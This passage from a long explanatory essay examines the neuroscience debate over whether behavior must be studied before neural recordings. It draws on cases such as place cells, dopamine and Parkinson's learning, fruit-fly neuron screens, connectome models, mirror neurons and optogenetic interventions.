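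Differences in what the two studies tested may explain why their results seem to conflict. Chadwick and colleagues tested only place cells, whereas more than half of the neurons that Meshulam's team modeled were not place cells. The classical model that Meshulam's team outperformed used only location, so running speed might account for part of their result. How much cells depend on their peers may also vary across the hippocampus. Both teams studied the region CA1, and *Organization of hippocampal CA3 into correlated cell assemblies* (2023) reports that place cells in neighboring CA3 depend more on their peers.

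So researchers can use the error measure to detect that a behavioral description is incomplete, but not to identify what is missing. Chadwick and his co-authors knew to add direction and speed because other experiments had shown that place cells are sensitive to both. A small error also doesn't prove that a description is good. If greedy subjects' hearts always beat faster, greed and heart rate will predict the neurons' activity equally well, and only an experiment that separates the two can show which one matters.

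Buzsáki hoped that his measure would lead to an objective vocabulary for behavior, but it is better suited to testing terms than to producing them, because somebody has to choose a behavioral variable before the calculation can start. It is valuable as a test because it measures how much of the neurons' activity a claim about their function leaves unexplained, and such claims should come with that number.

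### Folk terms and scientific terms

Poeppel, who wrote the reply to Buzsáki with Federico Adolfi, studies speech and language at New York University, where Buzsáki also works. Poeppel and Adolfi agree that neuroscientists have published a lot of bad research of the kind Buzsáki describes, and that many of them mistake finding where something happens in the brain for explaining it. But they think he blames psychology as a whole for the faults of its everyday vocabulary. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished the manifest image of the world, which people use in ordinary life, from the scientific image. "Greed" belongs to the manifest image and is useful there, since nobody could explain a friend's investments in terms of sodium channels. Poeppel and Adolfi say that cognitive scientists break such concepts into parts before looking for anything in the brain.

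Their example is understanding speech. Serious researchers no longer look for a single language mechanism in the brain. Linguists have divided speech into units such as the syllable, the phoneme (a speech sound that distinguishes one word from another) and the morpheme (the smallest part of a word that carries meaning). The evidence for these units comes from comparisons between languages, children's learning, brain injuries and computer models, not from introspection. Neuroscientists can then ask how neurons handle syllables, which is a more manageable question.

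This answer works well for language but is less convincing for attention or emotion, which Poeppel and Adolfi discuss in much less detail. Cisek raised this problem with Poeppel, arguing that psychologists have split the old categories into smaller ones but hardly changed the overall scheme. Poeppel replied that starting from the brain might well lead to a different scheme, and that only research could tell. Poeppel was conceding something important by treating psychological terms as hypotheses that neural evidence could overturn.

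### Whether neural evidence should have the last word

Poeppel and Adolfi's second objection is that Buzsáki ranks evidence by where it comes from. He accepts a pattern of brain activity as real once someone has measured it, but doubts a psychological concept until someone finds its mechanism. They see no reason for this difference. Neuroscientists' list of the brain's parts might be wrong too, and in the debate Poeppel wondered whether the basic unit of computation is a group of cells rather than the neuron. In his guide to the dispute, Adolfi recommends treating both the psychological concepts and the list of brain parts as hypotheses.

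In the same debate, Buzsáki defended the ranking, saying that brain mechanisms "should be the arbitrators" between psychological terms. He thought that analyzing concepts without checking them against the brain was just an exercise, and he used Poeppel's own research as an example. Speech reaches the ear as a continuous sound, which listeners have to divide into pieces before they can understand it. Poeppel and others proposed that brain rhythms divide it. Buzsáki pointed out that he and his colleagues had studied those rhythms without considering language, so their work independently supports the idea that the brain divides speech in this way.

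Poeppel answered that the rhythms were useful because researchers already knew that listeners have to divide speech into pieces. He added that listening experiments support the idea without any brain recordings. Speech becomes unintelligible when experimenters remove the cues that let people divide it up, and intelligible again when they put rhythmic markers back in.

Poeppel has the stronger argument in this exchange. The listening experiments show that people need the cues, and no recording could show that as directly. But it takes neural evidence to show whether a brain rhythm does the cutting. The kind of evidence that should decide a dispute depends on the question, so a general ranking is of little use. Poeppel and Adolfi value neural findings as a way to choose between rival explanations, and deny only that such findings are decisive on every question.

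### Background assumptions and abduction

Their third objection concerns how brain-first research works in practice. They contrast two questions, "What is the mechanism for X?" and "What is Y a mechanism for?" In their barn owl example, a researcher who starts from the first question wants to know how owls locate sounds in the dark, while one who starts from the second looks at the delay lines in the owl's brain and asks what they are for. Poeppel and Adolfi doubt that anyone would have measured the delay lines so carefully without already suspecting that they were involved in hearing. They also cite the worm's connectome and the microprocessor study as signs that it is hard to get from hardware to function.

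Poeppel and Adolfi find the same hidden assumptions in Buzsáki's book. They call its pattern an "implementation sandwich", in which a psychological idea is followed by a detailed description of neurons and then by a fuller psychological idea. One example is the sharp wave ripple, a brief burst of activity in the hippocampus that biologists have found in nearly every mammal they have examined. Buzsáki describes the physiology at length, then interprets the ripple as a subconscious search through stored experience for what might happen next. Poeppel and Adolfi object that nothing in the timing of a ripple suggests a search or a future, so he must have taken those ideas from psychology.

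Krakauer pressed the same point in a recorded question for the podcast. He challenged Buzsáki to take a sentence from the book, which says that people had to imagine tools before they could make them, and restate it using only words for neurons and circuits. Buzsáki did not try, but replied that he had never meant that researchers could look into a brain without preconceptions and wait for concepts to come out. "We always go with something in it," he had said a little earlier. He also rejected building an understanding of the brain from its smallest parts, an approach he associated with Henry Markram's original plan for the Human Brain Project.

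Poeppel and Adolfi describe scientific discovery as abduction, a term from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce that is also known as inference to the best explanation. A researcher uses observations and background knowledge to come up with several possible explanations, then accepts the one that explains the observations best. Poeppel and Adolfi present this as more realistic than the picture in Buzsáki's essay, where science advances by rejecting null hypotheses and psychology is in trouble because nobody can say what the null hypothesis of the mind would be. A researcher who reasons abductively does not need a null hypothesis, only rival explanations and some evidence that favors one of them.

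This is a persuasive description of how neuroscientists think, but it gives little support to the claim that they must study behavior first. Abduction can begin with any puzzling observation, whether a ripple in the hippocampus or an owl catching a mouse in the dark. The background knowledge it requires need not come from behavioral experiments. People knew that animals remember places before anyone tested it in a maze. The sandwich better supports the claim that neuroscientists need psychological terms, since Buzsáki could not say what ripples are for without them. Even so, he might be able to improve those terms afterwards, which is most of what he now asks for.

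Poeppel and Adolfi accept that Buzsáki's brain-first approach produces results, and write that to say it does not work "would be factually incorrect". Adolfi explains that they were criticizing Buzsáki's account of how such research makes progress, not the research itself. This matters for the behavior-first critique because Poeppel, one of its five authors, has granted that neuroscientists can succeed by starting with the brain, provided they admit what they already assume about behavior.

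Adolfi suspects that some of the remaining disagreement comes from what each side studies, since one scientist may be thinking of human language and another of rats in a maze. Buzsáki likewise allowed that it might be too early to abandon the traditional approach in parts of cognitive neuroscience, where nothing can yet replace it. If they are right, the best starting point depends on the state of a field's concepts. Speech researchers can start from units that linguists have tested in many ways, but researchers studying theta in the 1970s had a long list of terms and no good way to choose among them, so they had more reason to begin with brain recordings.

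## Neural data as a source of hypotheses about behavior

Poeppel and Adolfi grant that neuroscientists can make progress by starting with the brain. For example, a recording, a wiring map or an experiment that stimulates neurons could give someone a new idea about an animal's behavior, which researchers could then check with behavioral tests. If this happens often, the advice to do the behavioral work first is poor, because nobody would think of some of the best behavioral experiments without the neural data.

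A neural recording can suggest a true hypothesis about behavior even when researchers misread it, but confirming the hypothesis requires a behavioral experiment whose result could have gone against it. This is what Krakauer and colleagues mean when they ask for "either/or" hypotheses. People who make this reply can accept that requirement, since they deny only that the behavioral experiment has to come before the neural one.

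The reply works only if the neural data also suggest something about behavior. Many well-known discoveries show which neurons control an action that was already familiar. These discoveries do little to answer Krakauer, who has never denied that researchers can find the neurons for a behavior they already know about.

### Yuste's objection about tools

Krakauer thinks there are few good examples of anyone working out an algorithm by starting from neural tissue. Rafael Yuste thinks this is because, until recently, nobody could see enough of the tissue. He told The Atlantic in 2017 that studying individual neurons was like watching television one pixel at a time. If he is right, the poor record of brain-first research is weak evidence about its prospects.

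Krakauer and colleagues had already answered a similar argument from a 2015 review by Yuste, who argued that groups of neurons enter states that no one could detect by recording one cell at a time. They replied that he offered no theory to connect those states to behavior. They also pointed out that neuroscientists had the same argument in 1980 about the small circuits that generate rhythmic movements. One researcher called for ever more detailed descriptions of each cell and connection, and many commentators answered that describing one level more fully does not show how it connects to the next.

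Krakauer told The Atlantic that it is a fallacy to think understanding of the whole organism will "automatically ensue" from seeing whole circuits. He is right, but Yuste's objection requires only that people who can see a whole circuit come up with good hypotheses more often than people who can't.

The simulated microprocessor is some evidence against him, since Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording could observe every transistor and still did not recover the chip's design. But their behavioral data were ten seconds of each video game with nobody playing. Krakauer and colleagues also criticize this, although they think that a recording of a complete game would not have helped without a hypothesis about the game. The experiment therefore can't show how well a complete recording of a system's parts works alongside a decent record of its behavior.

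### Place cells and the spatial map

After surgeons in Montreal found that removing the hippocampus and nearby tissue from patients with epilepsy caused severe amnesia, John O'Keefe wanted to record from the hippocampus to "see what memories looked like", as he recalled in a lecture quoted by Big Think. He did not set out to study how rats find their way.

In *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971) describe fixing up to eight fine electrodes to each rat's skull and putting the rat on a 24 by 36 centimeter platform with a curtain around three sides. They noted when cells fired as the rat walked, ate, groomed, slept or sniffed at things. They also tried clicks, whistles, moving lights, odors and touch. Burgess (2014), in *The 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, explains that O'Keefe favored this kind of broad survey over testing a precise hypothesis because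 so little was known about what the hippocampus did.

The survey covered 76 units (signals that seem to come from single cells) in 23 rats. Of these, 21 fired during certain movements, 14 were related to arousal or attention, and two were related to what the rat expected. The researchers could not interpret another 31. The remaining eight fired only or mainly when the rat was on a particular part of the platform and facing a particular way. The clearest example fired only if a hand was also resting on the rat's back, and it stopped responding when the lights went out.

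O'Keefe and Dostrovsky proposed, based on these eight units, that the hippocampus gives the rest of the brain a map of the animal's surroundings. Burgess calls the initial support apparently weak, but says O'Keefe was encouraged because the last seven cells he recorded were all of this kind, which suggested that the electrodes had finally reached the right spot.

Much was already known about the behavior before the recordings. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky begin their paper by noting that rats with hippocampal damage do badly in mazes and ignore drastic changes around them. They also cite the psychologist Edward Tolman, who argued in 1948 that rats form cognitive maps. According to a background paper for the 2014 Nobel Prize, which O'Keefe shared, Tolman's kind of theory "found its representation in the brain" through O'Keefe's discoveries. So the idea that rats use maps came from psychology, and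 the recordings suggested where the map was. Even that finding surprised the researchers, according to O'Keefe's remarks in Nordic Life Science's *John O’Keefe*.

The recordings did lead to new behavioral research, though. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky predicted that a rat without the map could not find its way to a place by an unfamiliar route and would have to rely on simpler rules, such as turning left at the junction or following a smell. In the early 1980s Richard Morris devised a way to test this sort of prediction. He explains in *Morris water maze* (2008) that he was working in a marine laboratory, walked past tanks of sea creatures every day, and wondered whether a swimming maze for rats could show what place cells were for.

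Morris's rats swim in a round pool of cloudy water until they find a platform just below the surface. They start from a different point each time and have no nearby landmarks, so they have to use the layout of the room. After training, the experimenter removes the platform and lets the rat swim for 60 seconds. A normal rat keeps crossing the spot where the platform was, but rats with hippocampal damage do poorly.

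Later versions of the test complicated the result. Morris reports that rats with hippocampal damage can search quite accurately after a great deal of extra training. In another version, the platform moves every day. Normal rats usually learn the new location after finding it once, but rats with no hippocampus never do, however long they train. This suggests that the hippocampus matters more for learning a new place quickly than for knowing any place at all. Only behavioral tests could have revealed this distinction. The account is still incomplete, since *Behavior is movement only but how to interpret it*, a 2022 review, describes effects of hippocampal damage in mice that current theories did not predict.

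Skeptics also asked whether the cells were responding to something simpler than place, such as a smell on the floor. O'Keefe showed that moving distant landmarks rotated the cells' preferred locations. When he provided no landmarks, according to Burgess, nobody could predict how those locations would be oriented. But the cells still agreed with one another and with where the rat chose to go, so recording from them helped predict what the animal would do.

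Grid cells are a clearer example of a surprising finding. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel had reasoned that an animal with a map would also need a sense of direction and a way to track how far it had moved. May-Britt and Edvard Moser recorded from an area that feeds into the hippocampus and found cells that each fire at many points. Using larger boxes, they saw that these points formed a regular grid of equilateral triangles, even though the rats wandered irregularly. No study of rats' behavior had led anyone to expect this pattern. It suggested that the brain tracks position by adding up the animal's own movements, but in 2014 Burgess still considered how the brain uses this code an open question.

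### Learning from reward and error in Parkinson's disease

The critics cite research on Parkinson's disease, in which people lose cells that produce dopamine, as a success for their approach. Krakauer and his co-workers asked patients to reach for objects at different speeds and found that the patients could move as fast as healthy people but were unconsciously reluctant to do so. Experiments on mice then found brain cells that fit this account. Michael Frank, Lauren Seeberger and Randall O'Reilly worked in the opposite direction in *By Carrot or by Stick* (2004), using a model of brain circuitry to predict how Parkinson's patients would behave.

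Dopamine neurons fire more than usual when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse. Frank's team built this into a computer model of the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions. In the model, a burst of dopamine strengthens a "Go" pathway, which teaches a person to repeat an action, and a dip strengthens a "NoGo" pathway, which teaches them to avoid it. Parkinson's medication raises dopamine, so it should help patients learn from reward but mask the dips they need to learn from mistakes. Patients who have stopped taking it should show the reverse pattern.

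*Effects of dopamine on reinforcement learning and consolidation in Parkinson's disease* (Grogan, Tsivos and colleagues, 2017) explains how Frank's team tested this. Participants see two unfamiliar symbols, choose one and find out whether it was correct. In the easiest pair, symbol A is correct 80 percent of the time and symbol B 20 percent. Someone who prefers A to B may have learned that A is good or that B is bad. To tell which, the experimenters then put the symbols in new pairs and give no feedback. People who choose A from the new pairs have learned from reward, and people who avoid B have learned from error.

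As predicted, patients on medication chose A more and avoided B less than patients off medication. Those off medication even avoided B better than healthy people of the same age, so the disease seemed to have improved one kind of learning.

Research on Parkinson's disease comes close to showing that neural data can suggest hypotheses about behavior. Researchers already knew that Parkinson's patients have trouble learning by trial and error, and psychologists had long distinguished reward from punishment. But the hypothesis that medication changes whether patients learn more from reward or from punishment came from a model of dopamine and its receptors. It seems unlikely that someone studying only behavior would have looked for a kind of learning at which untreated patients do better than healthy people.

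Confirming the hypothesis has proved harder. Grogan and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 18 patients, and in none of them did medication affect how well patients chose A or avoided B. The third experiment exactly repeated the original test, but its participants learned poorly. Patients answered about 62 percent of trials correctly, and healthy people about 57 percent. In 14 of their 36 sessions, patients got the easiest pair wrong at least half the time. Participants learned better in the first two experiments, which used modified versions of the task, but medication still had no effect.

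Other researchers found that dopamine might change how people choose rather than how they learn. One team waited an hour between training and testing, so that patients could learn off medication and take the test on it. Medication affected patients' choices when they took it before the test, but not when they took it before training. Another team told participants only after training which outcomes stood for winning and losing money. The medication effect still appeared, even though nobody had received a reward while learning.

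Reviews of other studies give the hypothesis partial support at best. *Disrupted reward processing in Parkinson's disease and its relationship with dopamine state* (Costello, Berry and colleagues, 2021) pooled 37 studies of learning from feedback. Patients on medication did 0.45 standard deviations worse than healthy people, while patients off medication had a smaller deficit that was not statistically significant. But only four studies compared the same patients on and off medication, and they found no clear difference. The review also excluded tasks where the only feedback is "correct" or "incorrect", such as the one Frank's team used. *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans*, a 2025 review of 107 drug studies, found that dopamine slightly improves people's learning from and sensitivity to rewards but has a negligible overall effect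 on how they handle punishment. The prediction about reward has therefore held up better than the one about errors, and testing both required behavioral experiments.

### Switching on neurons in flies

Fruit flies let researchers search for hypotheses on a much larger scale. Geneticists have bred thousands of lines of flies, and in each line researchers can target a particular set of neurons. They can switch on these neurons in one line after another and film what the flies do.

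Bidaye and colleagues (2014), in *Neuronal Control of Drosophila Walking Direction*, searched for flies that walked abnormally. They used a technique that activates chosen neurons at 30°C but not at 24°C. They tested several thousand flies and found four lines that walked backward when warm, according to *Moonwalker flies backing up*, an article from the IMP, the Vienna institute where they did the work. The team traced the effect to a type of neuron, which they named MDN, that carries signals down from the brain. Activating these neurons made flies walk backward when they would normally go forward. Flies also needed these neurons to back away from a barrier they could not cross.

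This is excellent work, but it gives the reply little support. Researchers already knew that flies can walk backward, and the screen could find the neurons because they could already recognize the behavior. The new hypothesis was about which neurons control it. Later recordings showed that MDN neurons respond when something touches the antennae, which begins to suggest something about behavior, namely which sensations make a fly retreat.

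In *Mapping the Neural Substrates of Behavior*, Robie, Hirokawa and colleagues (2017) activated neurons in 2,204 fly lines, filmed 400,000 flies, and trained software to label what each fly was doing in each frame. By comparing the labels with images of each line's neurons, they mapped which brain regions went with which behaviors. They used the maps to form hypotheses about the regions behind courtship, aggression, walking and sleep, and followed up one of these to find a small group of neurons that help control walking.

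Their most interesting result for this debate was that activating a line more often increased a whole suite of behaviors, such as those involved in mating, than changed a single action such as jumping. In the Simons Foundation's *New Dataset Explores Neuronal Basis of Behavior* (2017), a researcher named Leifer suggested that the brain might be wired to turn such suites up together. That would be a hypothesis about behavior that came from stimulating neurons. But the result may have a less interesting explanation. Leifer mentioned that the experimenters had kept the neurons active for a long time. Many lines also include dozens of unrelated cell types, so several behaviors might change because several circuits were switched on. To test the idea, researchers would have to see whether the same actions rise and fall together in flies whose neurons have not been stimulated.

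Screens like these depend heavily on the list of behaviors the software can recognize. Blanc, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical signature of subtle behavioral changes in large-scale assays*, analyzed how 280,716 fly larvae from 569 lines reacted to a puff of air after researchers silenced some of their neurons. Researchers usually sort a larva's actions into six types, including crawling, bending and rolling. Experts don't always agree on how to classify an action, and new experiments suggest that the list is too short. Blanc and colleagues warn that these ambiguities bias a screen toward neurons with large effects.

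To get around this, they trained a neural network to compress two seconds of a larva's movement into ten numbers, then use those numbers to reconstruct the movement and predict what came just before and after. They could then compare lines without deciding in advance what counts as an action. This weakens the critics' case a little, because a screen can show that some neurons affect behavior before anyone has named the effect. But most of the team's work went into describing behavior better, as the critics would want.

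### Movements that nobody had measured

Two studies from 2019 tested Yuste's hopes for larger recordings more directly. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues, in *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity*, recorded more than 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. The neurons were active even when the mice had nothing to look at. This activity had a complicated structure, and some of it followed the movements of the animal's face and body, though many researchers would have treated it as noise. When the mice saw an image, their response to it added to this activity rather than replacing it.

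In *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, Musall, Kaufman and colleagues found much the same thing in mice trained to make decisions. They filmed the mice while recording activity across the surface of the brain. Movements, especially those the task did not require, accounted for more of the activity than the task did. Some of these unrequired movements occurred at regular points in each trial, so an experimenter who had not filmed the mice could easily have mistaken the accompanying activity for signals about the decision.

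For years, researchers running experiments of this kind had described the task precisely but knew very little about what else the animal was doing. Anne Churchland, whose laboratory ran the second study, had complained to The Atlantic in 2017 that behavior in neuroscience is often "an afterthought", and her team's result supports her.

It also supports Yuste. Activity that looks like noise in one neuron is easier to recognize as a signal when thousands of neurons share it. Researchers already knew that mice fidget, but recording 10,000 neurons gave them a reason to measure movements they had been ignoring. They then used cameras to identify which movements mattered.

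### From the worm's wiring to models of the fly

The roundworm's wiring diagram is the critics' favorite example of neural data that suggested too little about behavior. Poeppel and Adolfi quote the neuroscientist Tony Movshon, who said in 2012 that "that connectome by itself has not explained anything". But he also described it as a foundation on which people had built many elegant experiments.

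Movshon's verdict now needs some qualification, because biologists have mapped the much larger brain of the fruit fly and built models from the maps. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modeled 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system. They took the connections between cells from the map and estimated how individual cells behave, which the map doesn't show, by training the model to detect motion in films. They never fitted it to recordings from real neurons, yet its activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

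That is a striking success for wiring maps, but the team relied on earlier research showing that this part of the fly's brain detects motion. Without that research, they would not have known what to train the model to do. Krakauer and colleagues could cite the study as a case in which knowing what problem a circuit solves allowed researchers to make sense of its parts.

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 125,000 neurons, nearly the whole fly brain, without training the model. They used simple rules for when a cell fires and the map's information about which cells excite or inhibit others. When they activated the simulated cells that taste sugar, the model predicted which neurons a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted how different tastes combine to encourage or suppress feeding. The team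 checked several predictions in living flies.

The predictions about combined tastes are the closest anyone has come to getting a hypothesis about behavior from a wiring map. The researchers again needed some behavioral knowledge to begin with, because they had to know which cells detect sugar and which move the fly's mouthparts. But they did not need to start with a detailed account of how flies weigh one taste against another, and the simulation helped them find one.

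A wiring map may still not be enough to predict neural activity in other circuits. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied pairs of artificial networks with identical wiring but different properties in their individual cells. They found that the wiring often did little to determine a network's activity, but that recordings from a few cells removed much of the uncertainty. This helps explain why the worm's map was disappointing on its own, and it is encouraging for Yuste, who wants recordings of whole circuits to go with the maps.

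### Mirror neurons and the missing test

The best-known failure of using neural data to generate hypotheses about behavior began in the early 1990s, when researchers discovered mirror neurons in the monkey's premotor cortex, an area involved in preparing movements. Surprisingly, the same cells responded both when a monkey performed an action and when it watched one, which was a good reason to ask how monkeys perceive the actions of others.

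Many researchers then concluded that a monkey watching another animal act understands what that animal intends. As Krakauer and colleagues reconstruct the argument, an experimenter can tell from these cells what a monkey intends when it acts, and can read the same intention from the same cells when the monkey watches another animal do the same thing.

The last step does not follow. The cells might fire because the monkey is preparing to do something similar, or because it has learned to associate the sight of a grasping hand with the feeling of grasping. Neither explanation requires the monkey to understand the other animal's intentions. Deciding between these possibilities would require a task that a monkey can solve only if it understands what the other animal is trying to do. The usual experiments had no such task and used behavior only to make the neurons fire. In Krakauer and colleagues'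 view, the experimenters therefore mistook an interpretation for a result.

Researchers repeated the mirror neuron experiment in many variations on monkeys and humans, almost always with the same design. Showing again that the cells fire both when a subject performs an action and when it watches one is not evidence that they contribute to understanding the action. The Atlantic noted that people nonetheless proposed mirror neurons as the basis of empathy, language, autism and civilization. Krakauer and colleagues say that when researchers did test understanding, in human patients, the evidence did not support a role for mirror neurons.

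The mirror neuron recordings did not need to wait for studies of behavior. O'Keefe made a comparably bold leap from eight units to a map of space, but he and Dostrovsky said what a rat without the map would be unable to do, and Morris and others found ways to check. The researchers who applied the familiar word "understanding" to mirror neurons had no agreed way to measure it in a monkey. Knowing how an animal would behave without a psychological capacity is much more useful than knowing the term for that capacity.

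### Which of the critics' claims the cases defeat

The claim that neuroscience must study behavior before recording from neurons is false as a strict rule. O'Keefe's recordings prompted a new behavioral test, and the model built by Frank's team led to a prediction that behavioral research had not produced. Requiring the behavioral work first would have delayed both the test and the prediction.

The claim that behavior should be studied first is harder to assess if it is meant as a rule of thumb. These cases are famous, as are the critics' four success stories, and nobody has counted the recordings that suggested nothing useful. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky could not interpret 31 of their 76 units. The researchers who succeeded also knew a lot about behavior before they began, including Tolman's work on cognitive maps and the difficulties that Parkinson's patients have with trial-and-error learning.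 That is a reason to learn what is already known about a behavior before recording, but not to wait until somebody has described it fully.

The claim that neuroscientists need behavioral evidence is stronger. Behavioral experiments were needed to show that rats with hippocampal damage can still learn a location if they train long enough, and that dopamine may affect choices more than learning. The mirror neuron researchers went wrong because they skipped such experiments.

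The vocabulary claim mostly holds too, since people interpreted nearly all of these results with words such as "map", "reward" and "feeding" that they already had before they looked at any neurons. Grid cells are a partial exception, because the Mosers could describe the triangles in purely geometric terms, though they needed the idea of navigation to say what the triangles might be for. If further tests show that flies' actions do occur in the suites that Robie and colleagues observed, stimulating neurons will have helped to revise the categories of behavior, as Buzsáki has hoped.

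## Intervention, causal claims and understanding

Researchers in Vienna switched on the MDN neurons of fruit flies and learned that activity in those neurons can make a fly walk backward, which they could not have learned by filming flies. Many neuroscientists consider such experiments a good answer to the behavior-first critique. They reply that behavioral work may show what an animal does and in which circumstances, but that finding out which neurons are responsible requires intervening in the nervous system.

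The critics accept that much, so the dispute is about whether control of a behavior amounts to understanding it.

### Setting a variable from outside

The philosopher James Woodward worked out the idea behind such experiments in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, X causes Y if setting X from outside would change Y. The intervention must fix X regardless of what normally controls X, and it must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. Sullivan (2016), in *Optogenetics, Pluralism and Progress*, considers this a good description of what neuroscientists are trying to do when they silence a brain area and compare the animals with a control group.

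Suppose neuron N fires whenever stimulus S is on and never otherwise, and an animal performs behavior B on 90 percent of trials with S and 10 percent of trials without it. Recordings from N will show that B occurs on 90 percent of trials in which N fires and 10 percent of trials in which it doesn't. The figures would be the same whether N drives B or S drives B by another route and N has no part in it. More recordings would not distinguish these cases, because they would never include a trial in which S is on and N is silent.

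An experimenter can create such trials by silencing N while S is on. The behavior then drops to 10 percent if N drives B, but stays at 90 percent if S drives B by another route.

Now add a backup. N drives B in the intact animal, but it also holds a second neuron, M, in check. When N falls silent, M takes over and drives B instead. Silencing N leaves the behavior at 90 percent, exactly as if N had nothing to do with it, so a null result does not clear N. Other interventions can tell the cases apart:

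| How often B occurs | N drives B | S drives B by another route | N drives B, with M as backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording only, S on | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Silence N, S on | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Silence N and M, S on | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Activate N, S off | 90% | 10% | 90% |

Woodward deals with backups by asking what would happen if the experimenter changed N and held everything else fixed. If M stays silent, as before, silencing N lowers B to 10 percent. This is difficult in practice because the experimenter has to know about M. The prairie voles that bonded without an oxytocin receptor may be a real example of an unknown backup.

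### Interventions on the stimulus

The reply that causal claims need intervention does not contradict Krakauer and colleagues, who leave tests of causality to neural interventions. It does count against trying to identify neural causes from behavior alone, because the animals in all three columns of the table behave identically until someone intervenes on their neurons.

If anything, the critics concede too much by leaving causality to the people who manipulate neurons. In the example, the experimenter intervenes by deciding when to turn S on, and the jump in B from 10 to 90 percent shows that S causes B. The ear molds in the sound localization study were also an intervention, as was the altered field that Watanabe and Takeda played back to their electric fish. Behavioral researchers have made causal discoveries this way for as long as they have done experiments, though they cannot tell from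 such experiments which neurons lie between the stimulus and the response.

Testing a causal claim requires intervention, but this is a reason to intervene on neurons only when the claim is about neural causes. To find out whether a rat relies on landmarks or on smells, a researcher can move the landmarks. Even the simplest neural intervention requires some behavioral measurement first, because an experimenter who silences a group of neurons learns little without knowing how often the animal performs the behavior in question without the intervention.

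### Bickle's case for molecules and cells

The philosopher John Bickle thinks that neural interventions can yield direct explanations of behavior. Sullivan quotes his 2006 description of the method: "intervene cellular/molecularly and track behaviorally". Researchers alter a molecule or a type of cell, then measure the animal's performance on a test that psychologists already accept as a test of, for example, memory. If the alteration reliably changes performance, and biologists can trace the effects from the molecule to the cell and onward, Bickle holds that the molecular account explains the behavior. Psychological accounts still help researchers decide where to intervene and what to measure, but in his view they no longer explain the behavior.

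This view has considerable merit. Control is a demanding standard, and many psychological explanations have never enabled anyone to change anything. It may be the standard that matters most in medicine. Lewis, Calipari and Siciliano (2021), in *Toward Standardized Guidelines for Investigating Neural Circuit Control of Behavior*, imagine a manipulation that makes rats press a lever for cocaine less often. It might work by affecting attention, motivation or something else. If the same manipulation also reduces cocaine use in patients, doctors will care less about how it works than about whether its benefits outweigh its harms.

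Krakauer and colleagues object to Bickle's proposal that molecular biology should be the model for understanding in neuroscience, calling it a "totalizing reductionist view". According to Sullivan, researchers who manipulate one brain area and measure the effect on behavior rarely examine what happens in the areas in between. Without those intermediate steps, their work doesn't meet even Bickle's own conditions for a molecular explanation.

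Bickle also needs good behavioral tests, because studying a molecule can't show whether a test measures memory rather than fear or alertness. The vole studies showed how much a single test can miss. His method therefore depends on the evidence claim, even though he can reject the order claim and does not need behavioral research to supply the explanation.

### When interventions disagree

Older methods of intervention are imprecise. After surgeons remove brain tissue, an animal needs time to recover, and other areas may take over its function in the meantime. A mouse that lacks a gene from conception may develop differently in many ways. Drugs can spread too far or not far enough. Sullivan explains that optogenetics became so popular because it seemed to avoid these problems. Its effects seemed to be confined to the chosen neurons and to end when the light went off. Within about ten years,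 many journals had come to expect an optogenetic experiment.

In 2015 the neuroscientist Michael Häusser called optogenetic techniques powerful tools that can prove necessity and sufficiency. In the same article, György Buzsáki complained that his colleagues were making "outrageous claims about the novel method's power and specificity".

That year, Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard showed how much results can depend on the method. As Sullivan recounts, Kawai and colleagues had taught thirsty rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, to get water. Rats could not learn the sequence if they lost the forelimb area of the motor cortex before training, but those that lost it after training performed as well as before. The team concluded that rats need this area to learn the skill but not to perform it.

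Otchy and colleagues, from the same laboratory, then compared three interventions in trained rats:

- They injected one group with a small amount of muscimol, a drug that temporarily shuts down activity in the area. These rats performed much worse and could not make the fine paw movements they needed.
- In a second group, they used light to activate neurons in the area during the first press, which disrupted the sequence immediately.
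- They removed the area from a third group and let the rats heal for at least five days. These rats performed about as well as before.

Two of the methods suggested that the rats needed their motor cortex to perform the skill, but the third suggested that they did not. The team argued that relearning could not explain the recovery, because each rat returned to its own peculiar way of pressing without any practice. They found a similar disagreement in zebra finches. Destroying an area that feeds into the birds' song circuit did not affect songs they had already learned, but temporarily quieting it with muscimol did.

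Otchy and colleagues attributed the difference to acute off-target effects. Brain areas are so interconnected that a sudden change in one can disrupt others, including areas that could have functioned without its input. After a lesion, the other areas have time to adjust. The team's simulations suggested that neurons' tendency to return to their usual level of activity probably contributes to the recovery.

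In the worked example, silencing N might therefore lower B to 10 percent even though S drives B by another route, because the sudden silence disrupts that route. Researchers can misread a positive result as easily as a null one. The rats' performance did depend on the motor cortex in one sense, since abruptly disturbing it made them fail. But a circuit may need steady input from an area without getting the details of the movement from it, and a drop in performance does not distinguish between these two kinds of dependence.

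Sullivan borrows the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would very probably fail. To make optogenetic tests more severe, researchers have to know how the method goes wrong. Sullivan thinks they can find out only by comparing it with older methods and by considering more than one circuit and more than one behavior.

This gives the critics limited support. Ölveczky's team discovered the problem by comparing neural interventions, not by studying lever pressing more thoroughly. But the team could argue against relearning as an explanation only because it knew how each rat moved, and counting successful presses would not have shown this.

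### From a changed behavior to a circuit's function

The words "necessary" and "sufficient" also overstate what most experiments show. Even where N drives B in the worked example, B occurs on 10 percent of trials when N is silent and fails to occur on 10 percent when N fires, so N is strictly neither necessary nor sufficient. When N has a backup, it is sufficient in a loose sense but not necessary. Activating N also produces B only if the animal's other neurons and muscles are working properly.

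When researchers call neurons necessary or sufficient for a behavior, they usually mean that, under the conditions they tested, silencing the neurons made the behavior much rarer or activating them made it much more common. That is a sound causal claim, but not a complete account of the behavior. Alex Gomez-Marin, one of the five critics, argued in a separate 2017 paper that finding a necessary and sufficient circuit does not explain a behavior, and that neuroscientists who think it does have set their standards too low.

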